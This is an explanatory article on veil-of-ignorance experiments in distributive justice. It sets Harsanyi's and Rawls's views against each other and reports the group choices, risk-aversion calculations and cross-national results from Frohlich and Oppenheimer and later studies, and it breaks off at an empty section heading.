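# Laboratory experiments on distributive choice behind a veil of ignorance

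## What question does the veil of ignorance pose, and what do Harsanyi and Rawls answer?

The veil of ignorance is a condition in which people choose a distribution of goods, or a rule for making one, without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Economists and philosophers developed it in the mid-twentieth century to think about fairness. Someone who knows she will be rich has a reason to favour low taxes, and someone who knows she will be poor has a reason to favour high ones. Someone who doesn't know which she will be has to consider both possibilities. Part of this thought experiment can be reproduced in a laboratory. An experimenter can show people several ways of dividing a sum of money, have them choose one, and only then draw lots for the shares.

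Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report the best-known experiments of this kind. Groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland discussed rules for dividing income before knowing their own shares, and most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Neither of the veil's two leading theorists expected this choice. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind the veil would choose the highest average, while the philosopher John Rawls argued that they would choose whatever is best for the worst off. Harsanyi and Rawls start from similar premises but disagree about how a rational person should choose when she does not know what will happen to her.

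### Equal chances or the worst case

Harsanyi set out his answer in two short papers, published in 1953 and 1955. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that another economist, William Vickrey, had sketched the same idea in a single paragraph in 1945. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, restates the argument with an example. A man says he prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a wealthy capitalist now and would be a minor official under socialism. This is a personal preference, but it becomes a moral judgment if he chooses between the systems as though he had the same chance of landing in every position in each, which is 1/n in a society of n people.

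The rest comes from the standard theory of choice under risk. A utility function gives each outcome a number, chosen so that a consistent person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility: the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and added up. If the first position in a society carries utility u₁, the second u₂ and so on, then the society as a whole is worth

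(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

to someone who might end up anywhere in it. That expression is the society's average utility. A self-interested person behind Harsanyi's veil therefore makes the same choice as a utilitarian who wants people's average utility to be as high as possible.

Mongin separates two steps in Harsanyi's argument, one from impartiality to ignorance and another from ignorance to equal chances, and finds the second especially easy to criticize. A person who has no idea which position she will occupy also has no evidence that the chances are equal. Harsanyi can instead treat the equal chances as a moral principle that gives everyone's interests the same weight.

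Rawls's veil hides more than Harsanyi's. In *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes an "original position", a hypothetical meeting at which people agree on the principles for their society without knowing their class, intelligence, strength or aims in life. Rawls concludes that they would first secure equal basic liberties and then adopt the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged most. He measures advantage by primary goods, the things any citizen needs whatever their aims. These include rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, but experimenters usually study only income.

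Rawls gets from the veil to the difference principle through maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. A person who follows it judges each possible society only by how she would fare in its worst-off position. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, finds two reasons for this caution in Rawls's book. The parties are staking an entire life, and they have no sound basis for assigning probabilities. As Harsanyi notes, Rawls accepts equal chances as the reasonable ones if the parties are going to use probabilities at all, but he objects to using any that do not rest on evidence.

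Harsanyi replies that following maximin doesn't avoid probabilities, because a person who follows it behaves exactly as if the worst outcome were certain, or nearly so. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst possible outcome is a poor job if they stay and death in a plane crash if they go, so maximin requires the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. The example is effective against maximin as a rule for everyday life, but less clearly so against Rawls, who did not want his principle to depend on that rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the principle and the rule "very different things" and sets out to defend the principle without relying on the rule.

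Sharing a cake between two people illustrates the disagreement. If one cuts and the other chooses, the cutter will get the smaller piece, so she does best to make that piece as large as she can, which is maximin. If they instead toss a coin for the pieces, the cutter has an even chance of getting the larger one, and if she cares only about how much cake she can expect, any cut is as good as any other. But if an uneven cut somehow produced more cake in total, she would have a reason to cut unevenly, and how unevenly would depend on how much she minded the risk of getting the small piece. Laboratory experiments on the veil resemble the coin toss because a random draw assigns the shares.

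Frohlich and Oppenheimer took the disagreement as a sign that argument alone would not settle the question. Each theorist had to imagine what other people would choose, and each had relied on his own intuitions to do so. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare's remark that the people in Rawls's original position are "replicas of Rawls himself". They decided to ask real people instead, under a veil that hides much less than Rawls's does. It hid only which income each subject would receive, so subjects kept their tastes, memories and political views.

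They also predicted that groups would choose a compromise between the average and the minimum. They supported this partly with a 1981 model by Roger Howe and John Roemer, in which the choice behind the veil depends on how much the choosers dislike risk. When that dislike is moderate, the model points to a guaranteed minimum, with incomes above it free to vary.

### Four rules and one table

The subjects in these experiments received a booklet that described four rules:

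1. Maximize the floor. Choose the distribution in which the lowest income is highest. This is maximin applied to incomes, and it stands for the difference principle.
2. Maximize the average. Choose the distribution with the highest mean income. This stands for Harsanyi's average utilitarianism.
3. Maximize the average with a floor constraint. Discard every distribution whose lowest income is below a stated minimum, then take the highest average among those that remain.
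4. Maximize the average with a range constraint. Discard every distribution in which the gap between the highest and lowest incomes exceeds a stated amount, then take the highest average among those that remain.

Anyone who chose the third or fourth rule also had to name a dollar figure. Rawls had discussed and rejected both mixed rules in his book.

The booklet illustrated the rules with a sample problem containing four distributions of yearly household income. In its worked example, 5 percent of the population are in the highest class, 10 percent in the next, 50 percent in the middle, 25 percent below that and 10 percent at the bottom.

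| Income class | Share of population | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
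| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |
| Range | | $20,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 | $6,000 |
| Floor | | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |

Under Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances, the probability of being in a class equals that class's share of households. In a society of twenty households, with one in the top class, two in the next, ten in the middle, five below them and two at the bottom, an equal chance of being any household means a 10 percent chance of being in the bottom class, a 25 percent chance of being in the class above it, and so on. The average for distribution 1 is then 0.05 × $32,000 + 0.10 × $27,000 + 0.50 × $24,000 + 0.25 × $13,000 + 0.10 × $12,000, or $20,750.

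Someone who wants to maximize the average would choose distribution 1, while someone who wants to maximize the floor would choose distribution 4, where the poorest households have $15,000 and the average is $2,700 lower than in distribution 1.

The distribution that a floor constraint selects depends on how high the floor is. With a floor of $12,000, all four distributions qualify, so the rule selects distribution 1, which has the highest average, as it would with no floor. A floor of $14,000 leaves distributions 3 and 4, and the rule selects distribution 3 because its average is higher. A floor of $15,000 leaves only distribution 4, the maximin choice. Two groups could therefore both report choosing "a floor constraint" when one had in effect chosen Harsanyi's answer and the other Rawls's.

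The range constraint works similarly, except that it can also select distribution 2. A limit of $6,000 selects distribution 4, $15,000 selects distribution 2, $17,000 selects distribution 3, and $20,000 allows distribution 1. No floor constraint can select distribution 2, because distribution 3 has both a higher floor and a higher average. Someone who prefers distribution 2 to distribution 3 for its narrower gap between top and bottom gives up $700 of average income and $1,000 at the bottom.

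The table also shows how much average income falls when the lowest income rises. Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 raises the lowest income by $2,000 and lowers the average by $900, or 45 cents for each dollar added at the bottom. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by another $1,000 and lowers the average by $1,800, or $1.80 for each dollar. The second move lowers the average more per dollar because it helps only the bottom tenth. The medium-low class stays at $16,000 and everyone above it loses, including the half of the population in the middle, whose income drops from $21,000 to $19,000. A preference for stopping at distribution 3 doesn't require an elaborate theory of justice, and may just reflect a judgment that the last $1,000 isn't worth the fall in average income.

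### How much risk aversion each choice takes

A person behind the veil might care about nothing but her own income and still turn down distribution 1, because it carries a 35 percent chance of ending up with $13,000 or less. To say how strongly she must dislike risk before she turns it down, economists use relative risk aversion, a number for how strongly a person prefers a safe amount to a gamble with a higher mean. The usual formula treats that number, r, as the same at every level of income:

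u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r), and u(x) = ln x when r = 1.

Here x is income and u(x) is its utility. When r is 0, every extra dollar adds the same utility, and the person simply wants the highest mean. As r rises, extra dollars count for less the richer she already is. At r = 2, for example, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to her at $40,000 as at $20,000. The formula has a convenient property for laboratory work. Multiplying every income by the same factor leaves the person's ranking of the distributions unchanged, so it makes no difference to her choice whether the entries are annual incomes or, at the rate Frohlich and Oppenheimer paid in the first part of their experiment, one dollar for every $10,000. (This assumes that she considers only the amounts in the table and ignores whatever else she owns.)

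With this function each distribution has a certainty equivalent: the sure income that the person would value exactly as much as a random place in that distribution. If pᵢ is the chance of landing in class i and xᵢ is that class's income, the certainty equivalent is

CE = [p₁x₁^(1−r) + p₂x₂^(1−r) + … + p₅x₅^(1−r)]^(1/(1−r)),

or, when r is 1, the geometric mean of the incomes weighted by the same chances. For the sample problem the figures come out as follows.

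| Relative risk aversion | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 | 1 |
| 1 | $19,720 | $18,885 | $19,469 | $17,957 | 1 |
| 2 | $18,635 | $18,612 | $19,100 | $17,861 | 3 |
| 5 | $15,984 | $17,726 | $18,087 | $17,564 | 3 |
| 10 | $14,179 | $16,258 | $16,847 | $17,089 | 4 |
| No upper limit | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 | 4 |

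The best choice changes from distribution 1 to distribution 3 at a coefficient of about 1.35, and from distribution 3 to distribution 4 at about 8. Distribution 2 is never best. For comparison, a person with a coefficient of 1.35 would exchange an even chance of $12,000 or $24,000, which is worth $18,000 on average, for a sure $16,600 or so. With a coefficient of 8, she would accept about $13,200, little more than the worse outcome.

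Across the wide range between those coefficients, a purely self-interested person picks distribution 3, which is also the choice under a floor constraint of $14,000. Her choice may be only prudence, even though it looks like a principled commitment to a social minimum. This is the main difficulty in interpreting choices made behind a veil, because the veil leads people concerned for the poor and people concerned for themselves to make the same choice.

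The last row of the table contains only the floors, and the formula shows why. Take the lowest income in a distribution, call it m, and rewrite each of the others as a multiple of it. The certainty equivalent becomes m times

[p₁(x₁/m)^(1−r) + … + p₅(x₅/m)^(1−r)]^(1/(1−r)).

For every class above the bottom, xᵢ/m is greater than 1, so raising it to an ever larger negative power drives it towards zero. The only term left inside the brackets is the bottom class's share of the population. The outer exponent also shrinks towards zero, which turns that share into 1 and leaves m, the lowest income. A person who ranks distributions by m is following maximin. Arrow made this point in 1973, with an exponent that equals r − 1 when utility depends on income in this way. He concluded that maximin is a limiting case of average utilitarianism rather than a rival to it. He also corrected Rawls for supposing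 that average utilitarians must be indifferent to risk, since the utilities they average already include any aversion to risk that people have. Average income is therefore a fair substitute for Harsanyi's rule only when r is 0.

A finite coefficient of 8 or 9 is enough to select the maximin distribution here because the table offers only four options. At r = 10, the person values distribution 4 at $17,089, well above its floor of $15,000, so she still gives weight to the better classes. Her choice matches maximin on this table, but she would choose differently on others. Suppose a fifth distribution gave the poorest tenth $14,900, which is $100 less than in distribution 4, and every other class $1,000 more. Maximin would rule it out because of the $100 loss. The person with a coefficient of 10 would accept it, at a certainty equivalent of $17,650, and would refuse only if her coefficient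 were about 35 or more. If the loss at the bottom were $10, that threshold would rise above 60. A person with any finite coefficient would accept a small enough loss at the bottom for a large enough gain elsewhere, whereas following maximin as a general rule requires refusing every such exchange.

Choosing distribution 4 from the original table therefore does not show that a subject holds Rawls's principle. If she is choosing only for herself and her tastes fit the formula, her coefficient is above 8. She may also care about the people at the bottom, whether or not she expects to be one of them.

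## What did Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups choose?

Of the 81 groups that reached a decision in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, 63 chose to maximize average income above a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose to maximize the average with no conditions, seven chose to limit the gap between the top and the bottom, and one chose to maximize the lowest income. The sessions lasted one to two hours. In most versions, the students first tried out the rules individually, for money, and then argued about them as a group.

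### From the booklet to the payment

The experimenters recruited five students at a time from university classes, choosing students who did not know one another well, and gave each one a desk and a booklet. The students read short descriptions of the four rules, ranked them from best to worst, and marked on a five-point scale how sure they were. They then worked through the sample problem, read more about how each rule picks out a distribution, and took a short test. Anyone who failed had to review the material and pass another version before continuing. All the students then ranked the rules again.

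Each student then made four choices alone, for money. Each choice came with a new table of four income distributions, including their averages, floors and ranges. The student chose a rule, which determined the distribution, and then drew a slip of paper from a bag to learn her income class. She received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what that class would have earned under the other rules. In the first table, a student who drew the lowest class got 60 cents if she had chosen to maximize the average and $1.30 if she had chosen to maximize the floor.

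The booklet's tables show what was at stake if a student applied the same rule all four times.

| Rule | Average total over four draws | Total if she drew the lowest class every time |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average | $9.64 | $3.40 |
| Maximize the average with a floor of $12,000 | $8.37 | $4.85 |
| Maximize the floor | $7.60 | $5.30 |

The tables also included distributions that had a high floor but were still unequal. In the third table, the distribution with the highest floor, $13,000, also had by far the highest top income, $100,000.

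After a third ranking, the five students had to agree on one rule for the whole group. They read that the stakes would now be much higher and that the distributions might look nothing like the ones they had seen. The experimenters had prepared a large set of distributions with five incomes each, and the students did not know how many there were or what incomes they contained. If a group chose to maximize the average, the experimenters would take a distribution with the highest average and assign its incomes by lot. A student could win $40 in this part.

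A group that wanted a floor therefore had to name one without knowing which floors were possible. If it named a floor higher than any distribution offered, it got the distribution with the highest floor, the same result as maximin. Groups could also invent rules, as long as a rule named no individual and always selected some distribution. This excluded strict equality, since the set might not contain an equal distribution, but a group could ask for the smallest range available.

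The discussion had to last at least five minutes and took about 25 on average. It ended only when all five agreed, first aloud and then by secret ballot, that they had nothing to add. They then voted in secret on two rules at a time, and a rule won only if all five preferred it to every alternative. If no rule won, any member could reopen the discussion. When a group gave up or ran out of time, the experimenters picked a distribution at random from the whole set and assigned its incomes by lot. The experimenters did not fine groups for failing to agree. At the end, the students filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and politics and ranked the rules one last time.

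### The count

The book covers 98 experiments with university students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The experimenters imposed a rule in ten of them and let the group choose in the other 88. Five of these 88 groups decided by majority vote and 83 needed unanimity. Seven groups failed to agree, all of them in Warsaw, where the experimenters called a vote after five minutes and did not let a deadlocked group go back to talking.

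Of the groups that reached a decision, 63 (78 percent) chose a floor constraint. The groups that decided include 18 that went on to work for their incomes under the rule they had chosen. Fifteen of those 18 chose a floor constraint, three of them with a range limit added, and the other three chose a range constraint. Excluding the working groups changes the floor constraint's share only slightly, to 76 percent (48 of the remaining 63), but reduces the number of groups that chose a range constraint from seven to four.

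The single group that maximized the floor was almost certainly Polish. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey's earlier paper, *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), reported the same overwhelming preference for a floor constraint, but no group that maximized the floor. Researchers in Warsaw replicated the first experiments, and the book's questionnaire data cover 99 Warsaw students, which implies at least twenty groups of five. Nine Warsaw groups chose a floor constraint, two a range constraint and one the average, and seven failed to agree. Maximizing the floor is the only outcome left for the twentieth group. The book's total probably differs from the earlier one because it includes these later sessions.

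Sixty-one groups named a dollar figure for the floor, ranging from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. The median was $12,000, and about half lay between $10,000 and $13,000. A floor of $12,000 makes no difference in the booklet's sample problem, but in the first of the paid tables it excludes two of the four distributions, including the one with the highest average. How far a typical group departed from Harsanyi's rule therefore depends on the incomes on offer, which the groups did not know when they chose.

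### Versions that drew attention to the worst outcome

Forty dollars is far less than the lifetime prospects at stake in Rawls's original position, and people who risk so little may see no reason to be cautious. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore varied the experiment in ways they expected to make students think harder about the lowest incomes. In one version, the tables for the individual choices had lower minimums and higher maximums. In another, the experimenters gave each student a $40 credit before the group discussion and explained that the group's rule would determine how much each student lost from it. Students could take home the same amounts as before, but a bad draw now looked like a loss. Some groups got both changes.

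| Version | Groups that decided | Floor constraint | Average | Range constraint | Maximum floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Losses from a $40 credit | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider spread of incomes | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Losses and wider spread | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| With work and taxes | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

None of the 30 groups that faced losses, a wider spread or both chose maximin, and seven chose to maximize the average. If these changes had made people more cautious, more groups should have chosen maximin.

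Losses may even have moved groups in the opposite direction from the one the experimenters expected. Among North American groups, none of the 14 in the basic version chose to maximize the average, compared with five of the 16 in the version with losses alone. If the two versions were equivalent, a gap at least that large would turn up about once in 22 tries, which is weak evidence given how many such comparisons the table allows. Such an effect is plausible, though, because Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists whose work on losses had suggested this version, also found that people often gamble to avoid a loss.

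The floors that groups set did not rise either. In Maryland, the four groups in the basic version that chose a floor constraint set floors averaging $12,125, while six groups with the wider spread averaged $9,770, a difference that chance could easily produce. In Manitoba, the averages were $10,357 with gains and $10,167 with losses. These results count against the idea that a slightly more alarming presentation would turn people towards Rawls's rule. They are weaker evidence of how people would choose if a great deal of money were at stake, because the new versions mainly changed how small sums looked.

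Early critics also worried that students who kept reading about justice might feel obliged to act justly, or to seem to in order to please the experimenters. Frohlich and Oppenheimer removed every mention of justice for six Maryland groups. "Principles" became "rules", and the booklet presented the experiment as a study of how committees distribute gains and losses. The new wording also reminded students of their own stake, for example by saying that the worst-off person "might be you". Four of the six groups still chose a floor constraint, with floors averaging $12,413, and the other two chose to maximize the average.

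Groups still preferred a floor when the language of justice was removed, but six groups were too few to detect anything less than a drastic change. Even if the new wording had cut the true share of groups choosing a floor constraint to one half, four or more of the six would still have chosen it about a third of the time.

### What the students argued about

The 349 pages of discussion transcripts show that most members of nearly every group wanted to stop people from falling below some minimum. Some said that people would otherwise go without food or shelter. Others gave more practical reasons. One student argued that bad nutrition and poor schooling keep people in poverty, and another expected poverty to cause crime, which everyone would pay for through insurance and health costs.

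The usual objection to a high floor was that it would weaken the incentive to work. Two students imagined people giving up on degrees, or on work altogether, if the floor were $18,000. Students also argued that people are entitled to what they earn, and some wanted to separate the poor who could not work from those who would not. In one exchange, a student proposed that society should be able to support at least 10 percent of its members. This student wanted to be rich too, but said, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Another thought 2 percent was enough, to cover widows, orphans and people unable to look after themselves, and said justice meant higher incomes for those who studied and contributed more.

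A guaranteed minimum income with no upper limit partly satisfied both sides of that argument. Fewer students favored the range constraint because it would have limited how much they could earn, a reason several of them gave.

Much of this had little to do with the experiment. In 63 of the 81 groups, a draw would assign the shares and nobody would work for the money, so a generous floor could not make anyone lazy or take away what anyone had earned. Frohlich and Oppenheimer do not sort their quotations by version, so some of the remarks may come from the 18 groups that expected to work. But they report that most groups discussed the payoffs as annual incomes in a society, sometimes switching back to the actual dollars at stake, and that only a few talked mainly about the dollars. Many students seem to have been answering a question about the economy they lived in, drawing on their existing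 beliefs about incentives.

The discussions also show how hard it is to separate self-interest from concern for others behind a veil. "What's best for society, we'd better figure, is best for us," one student said. A student in another group did distinguish them. He wanted to judge like a god looking down on society, and so favoured the highest average. If he were choosing for himself, he said, he would put the range constraint first, to be sure of a decent income. He persuaded the others to maximize the average, though one of them still hoped not to end up at the bottom. Contrary to what one might expect, self-interest led this student to a more equal rule than impartial concern did.

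### How opinions moved

The rankings show how much of the agreement existed before the groups began to talk. The table gives the percentage of students who ranked each rule first at three points in the session, with 414 students in the first two columns and 409 in the last.

| Rule ranked first | At the start | Just before the discussion | After the group's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 57% | 57% | 70% |
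| Maximize the average | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| Range constraint | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| Maximize the floor | 10% | 7% | 4% |

Between the first ranking and the discussion, 119 students changed their favourite rule. Average maximization gained the most, going from 83 supporters to 106. Most of the students who switched had by then made their paid choices and seen what each rule would have earned them. Another 93 changed their minds during the discussion and vote, and average maximization lost all the support it had gained. The floor constraint kept its supporters much better than any other rule. Only 14 of the 236 students who favoured it before the discussion had left it by the end, compared with 17 of the 29 who favoured maximizing the floor.

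The share of students who said they were sure or very sure of their rankings also rose, from about 65 percent at the start to 85 percent after the decision.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer emphasized these changes because they wanted the veil and the discussion to affect students' views, not just record the views they had brought. The evidence that this happened is mixed. The overall result is close to what a quick vote on first impressions would have produced. If groups of five had formed at random from students with the first-column preferences, and each group had adopted its members' most popular first choice, settling two-way ties by a coin toss, the floor constraint would have won in about 77 percent of groups, almost exactly its actual share. The discussions may still have mattered to individuals.

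The actual groups, however, had to persuade or accommodate their minorities. Only five of the 76 groups that reached unanimity began with all members favouring the same rule. In 56 of the 76, at least one member preferred a different rule from the one the group adopted, so the unanimous choice was often a compromise.

In some groups, the experimenters imposed a floor constraint and the students did not discuss the rules. Of these 50 students, 25 ranked the floor constraint first both before and after hearing that it would apply to them. The shift in the other groups therefore seems to come from discussing the rules, choosing one, or both. Some of it may also come from a wish to be consistent, since people who have just voted for a rule have a reason to rank it highly a few minutes later.

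### Whether background predicted the choice

A student behind this thin veil still knew whether her parents were rich, how she voted and what she expected to earn, and she could have chosen a rule accordingly. If such facts predicted the choice, the lottery would have failed to make people impartial, which would weaken Frohlich and Oppenheimer's claim that the result has ethical weight. They therefore checked for such links using the final questionnaire, which covered age, who paid for the student's education, how long each parent had been employed during her early childhood, future salary expectations, party and ideology, and attitudes to risk and redistribution.

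The researchers fitted a logit model, which estimates the probability of each group choice from the characteristics of the members. Members' rankings just before the discussion predicted which rule their group chose, as they should if the groups were choosing what their members wanted, but members' backgrounds did not. The analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of background, because fewer than twenty groups chose anything other than a floor constraint, and averaging the characteristics of five people reduces the differences between groups.

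The data on individuals are more informative, because several hundred people took part. The best combination of background variables accounted for 2.9 percent of the variation in initial support for a floor constraint and 3.5 percent for average maximization. Political attitudes predicted support for average maximization somewhat better. Students who favoured redistribution supported it less (a correlation of −0.29), and students who leaned Republican supported it more (0.21), but even the stronger of these correlations leaves more than 90 percent of the variation unexplained. Support for the floor constraint came from students of all political views and had almost no connection with attitudes to redistribution (a correlation of 0.09).

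Attitudes to risk did not predict the choice either, although in Howe and Roemer's model they should determine it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that the model had predicted the right rule for the wrong reason. But they measured risk attitudes crudely, with two hypothetical questions about how much a student would pay for a lottery ticket with a one-in-four chance of $50 and how little she would accept for a ticket with a one-in-three chance. Nobody bought or sold a ticket, so students had no reason to think hard about their answers, and careless answers could hide a real connection.

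Politics mattered much more for the level of the floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer combined four questions into an index of support for redistribution, asking for example whether government should ensure that poor people have a decent standard of living. Groups whose members scored higher set higher floors, with a correlation of 0.67 across all sites and 0.53 within North America. Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought the members agreed on the rule as impartial judges and then bargained over the amount. But the amount determines which distribution the rule selects, so a group's politics could still affect how it divided income.

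## Do groups in other countries and populations choose the same rule?

Students in Warsaw and adults in a large later study in the United States also preferred a guaranteed minimum to the other rules. Participants agreed much less about how high the minimum should be. The average minimum in Warsaw was nearly twice as high as in North America, and a difference of that size can change which distribution the rule selects.

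### Warsaw under communist rule

Frohlich and Oppenheimer treated Poland as their best test of whether the result depended on culture. During the sessions, Poland had a communist government, Manitoba had the only socialist government in North America, and Ronald Reagan was president of the United States. In *Principles of Distributive Justice*, Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) repeated the original experiment with Polish students. Nine of the 13 Warsaw groups that reached agreement chose a floor constraint. The students' individual rankings also put the floor constraint highest and maximizing the floor lowest. Lissowski and colleagues concluded that distributive justice involves more than the welfare of the poorest.

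The other seven groups failed to agree, probably because the Warsaw experimenters cut off discussion after five minutes. Frohlich and Oppenheimer call this departure from the original procedure inadvertent. A floor constraint's share in Warsaw would have been 80 percent (16 of 20) if all seven groups had settled on one, and 45 percent if none had. The failures suggest that the unanimity in North America depended partly on letting people talk until they agreed.

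The Warsaw groups that reached agreement were somewhat less uniform than their closest North American counterparts. Nine of the 13 chose a floor constraint, compared with all 14 North American groups in the basic version of the experiment. If the two populations had the same tendencies, all four exceptions would fall in Warsaw about once in 25 tries. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found no significant difference, but their comparison leaves out the group that almost certainly maximized the floor. The 14 out of 14 was also unusually high for North America, where 54 of 68 groups (79 percent) chose a floor constraint across all versions of the experiment, not very far from Warsaw's 69 percent.

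The Polish students arrived more supportive of redistribution than the North Americans, averaging 15.3 versus 13.3 on an index that runs from 4 to 20. They were also more inclined to see lifetime income as a matter of luck. But where students lived accounted for only 1.5 percent of the variation in their initial support for a floor constraint, which is good evidence that its appeal was not limited to one political system.

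The Polish votes are also harder to interpret as choices under risk because the Polish students cared less about the money. On a questionnaire, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they had come to earn money. North Americans averaged 3.6 and Poles 2.0. The Poles were also less likely to say that the expected payment was large enough to affect their choices. They therefore had little reason to worry about drawing a bad share, and their votes may reflect the society they wanted more than caution on their own behalf.

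### The same rule with different floors

Frohlich and Oppenheimer report the floors by site, for the groups that named a dollar figure.

| Site | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

The differences among the three North American sites are small enough to be chance. All three average floors are slightly above $10,000 a year, which the book uses as a hypothetical poverty level. Seven of the nine Warsaw groups set a floor of $18,000 or more, compared with only one of the 52 North American groups. The Warsaw figures are conversions from zlotys, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer also describe the Polish floors as much higher relative to local ideas of poverty and hardship.

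The gap matters because the level of the floor determines which distribution the rule selects. The result below comes from applying each group's figure to the booklet's sample problem and giving groups that asked for more than $15,000 the distribution with the highest floor.

| Distribution selected | North American groups | Warsaw groups |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1, with the highest average | 38 | 1 |
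| Distribution 3, a compromise | 9 | 0 |
| Distribution 4, with the highest floor | 5 | 8 |

In the sample problem, nearly three quarters of the North American floors lead to the distribution that average maximization would select, while eight of the nine Warsaw floors lead to the one that maximin would select. The groups were not voting on this table and might have chosen different floors if they had been. But if the converted amounts are on the same scale as the booklet's incomes, the typical Warsaw group wanted a minimum about as high as the problem's average income. A minimum can equal the average only if everyone has the same income, so some of these groups seem to have wanted a distribution much closer to equality than the name of their rule suggests.

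Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that the floors differ and argue that they should, because a fair minimum depends on what a society can provide. They imagine running the experiment in a reasonably prosperous medieval village, where nobody would propose anything like $10,000 a year. They suggest that the right standard may be an adequate minimum wage in the society concerned. On this view, people in different societies can choose the same rule but set different floors.

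Political attitudes explain the Polish result better than national wealth does. Adjusting the floor to what a country can afford is a sensible way to compare a rich society with a poor one, but it should have made the floor lower in Poland, which was poorer than the United States or Canada. Attitudes predicted the level of the floor within both Poland and North America, though they don't account for the whole gap. Alone, they explain 44 percent of the variation in floors, and adding the location raises this to 57 percent.

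Rawls objected to mixed rules of this kind partly because he could not see how people behind a veil would agree on the level of the minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that real groups managed it through discussion and compromise. The groups did agree, but each settled on its own figure, so Rawls's objection still applies to the hope that the veil will lead everyone to the same division of income. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that most people, asked to choose without knowing their own position, will want some minimum.

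### A larger and older American sample

The best evidence from outside the original series comes from *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012), which used Frohlich and Oppenheimer's procedure to study whether women have an equal voice in political discussion. Between August 2007 and February 2009, the researchers recruited students and local residents in a small town near the mid-Atlantic coast and a city in the Mountain West. Their analysis covers 470 people in 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and rolled a die to decide whether the group would choose its rule by majority vote or unanimously.

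As in 18 of the original groups, participants chose a rule and then earned money at a task they knew nothing about beforehand, in this case correcting spelling mistakes, instead of drawing their incomes by lot. *The Deliberative Justice Project*, the study's online appendix, reproduces the handbook they read. In it, maximizing the floor meant taxing higher incomes until everyone had at least 80 percent of the group's average. Maximizing the average was described as "no taxes or redistribution", with the slogan "I keep what I earn", and the floor constraint had the slogan "ensure everyone has enough to get by". These labels made the options sound more like positions in American politics than the original descriptions did.

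Participants ranked the four rules before the discussion, and their first choices closely resemble those of the students two decades earlier.

| Rule ranked first | Original students, at the start | Later participants, before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Floor constraint | 57% | 55–64% |
| Maximize the average (later, no redistribution) | 20% | 16% |
| Range constraint | 13% | about 9–18% |
| Maximize the floor | 10% | 11% |

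Two of the later figures are ranges because they are derived from summary statistics. The floor constraint had an average rank of 1.59, with a standard deviation of 0.83, which is possible only if between about 55 and 64 percent of people ranked it first. The range constraint's figure is the remainder. The close match is impressive given the changes in wording, the gap in time and the wider age range, 18 to 78. But the sample was still young, with an average age of 28, and most participants had at least some education beyond high school.

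The groups' decisions suggest the same preference, though less directly. After the discussion, 58 percent of participants were in a group that had adopted the rule they had ranked first. If every group had adopted a floor constraint, that percentage would equal the share who had ranked it first, 55 to 64 percent. The figure is therefore consistent with a near-consensus on the floor constraint, although other mixtures of choices could also produce it.

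These groups set much higher minimums than the original groups did, averaging $27,074 a year and ranging from nothing to $50,000. Inflation explains a good part of the rise. American consumer prices roughly doubled between the mid-1980s and the late 2000s, so the earlier North American average of about $10,900 would be about $22,000 in late-2000s dollars. The instruction in the participants' handbook to picture a household of at least three people living on one income may also have raised the minimums.

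Here again, a high floor could remove the difference between setting a floor and maximizing it. If a group did not earn enough to pay for the floor it had named, the experimenters reset the floor to 80 percent of the group's average, which is exactly what maximizing the floor would have given. With a floor of $27,074, this would happen whenever average earnings fell below about $33,800. A student in one of the original discussions had warned that too high a floor would be "kind of like maximizing the floor", and a man in the later study made almost the same remark.

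### Men, women and the level of the floor

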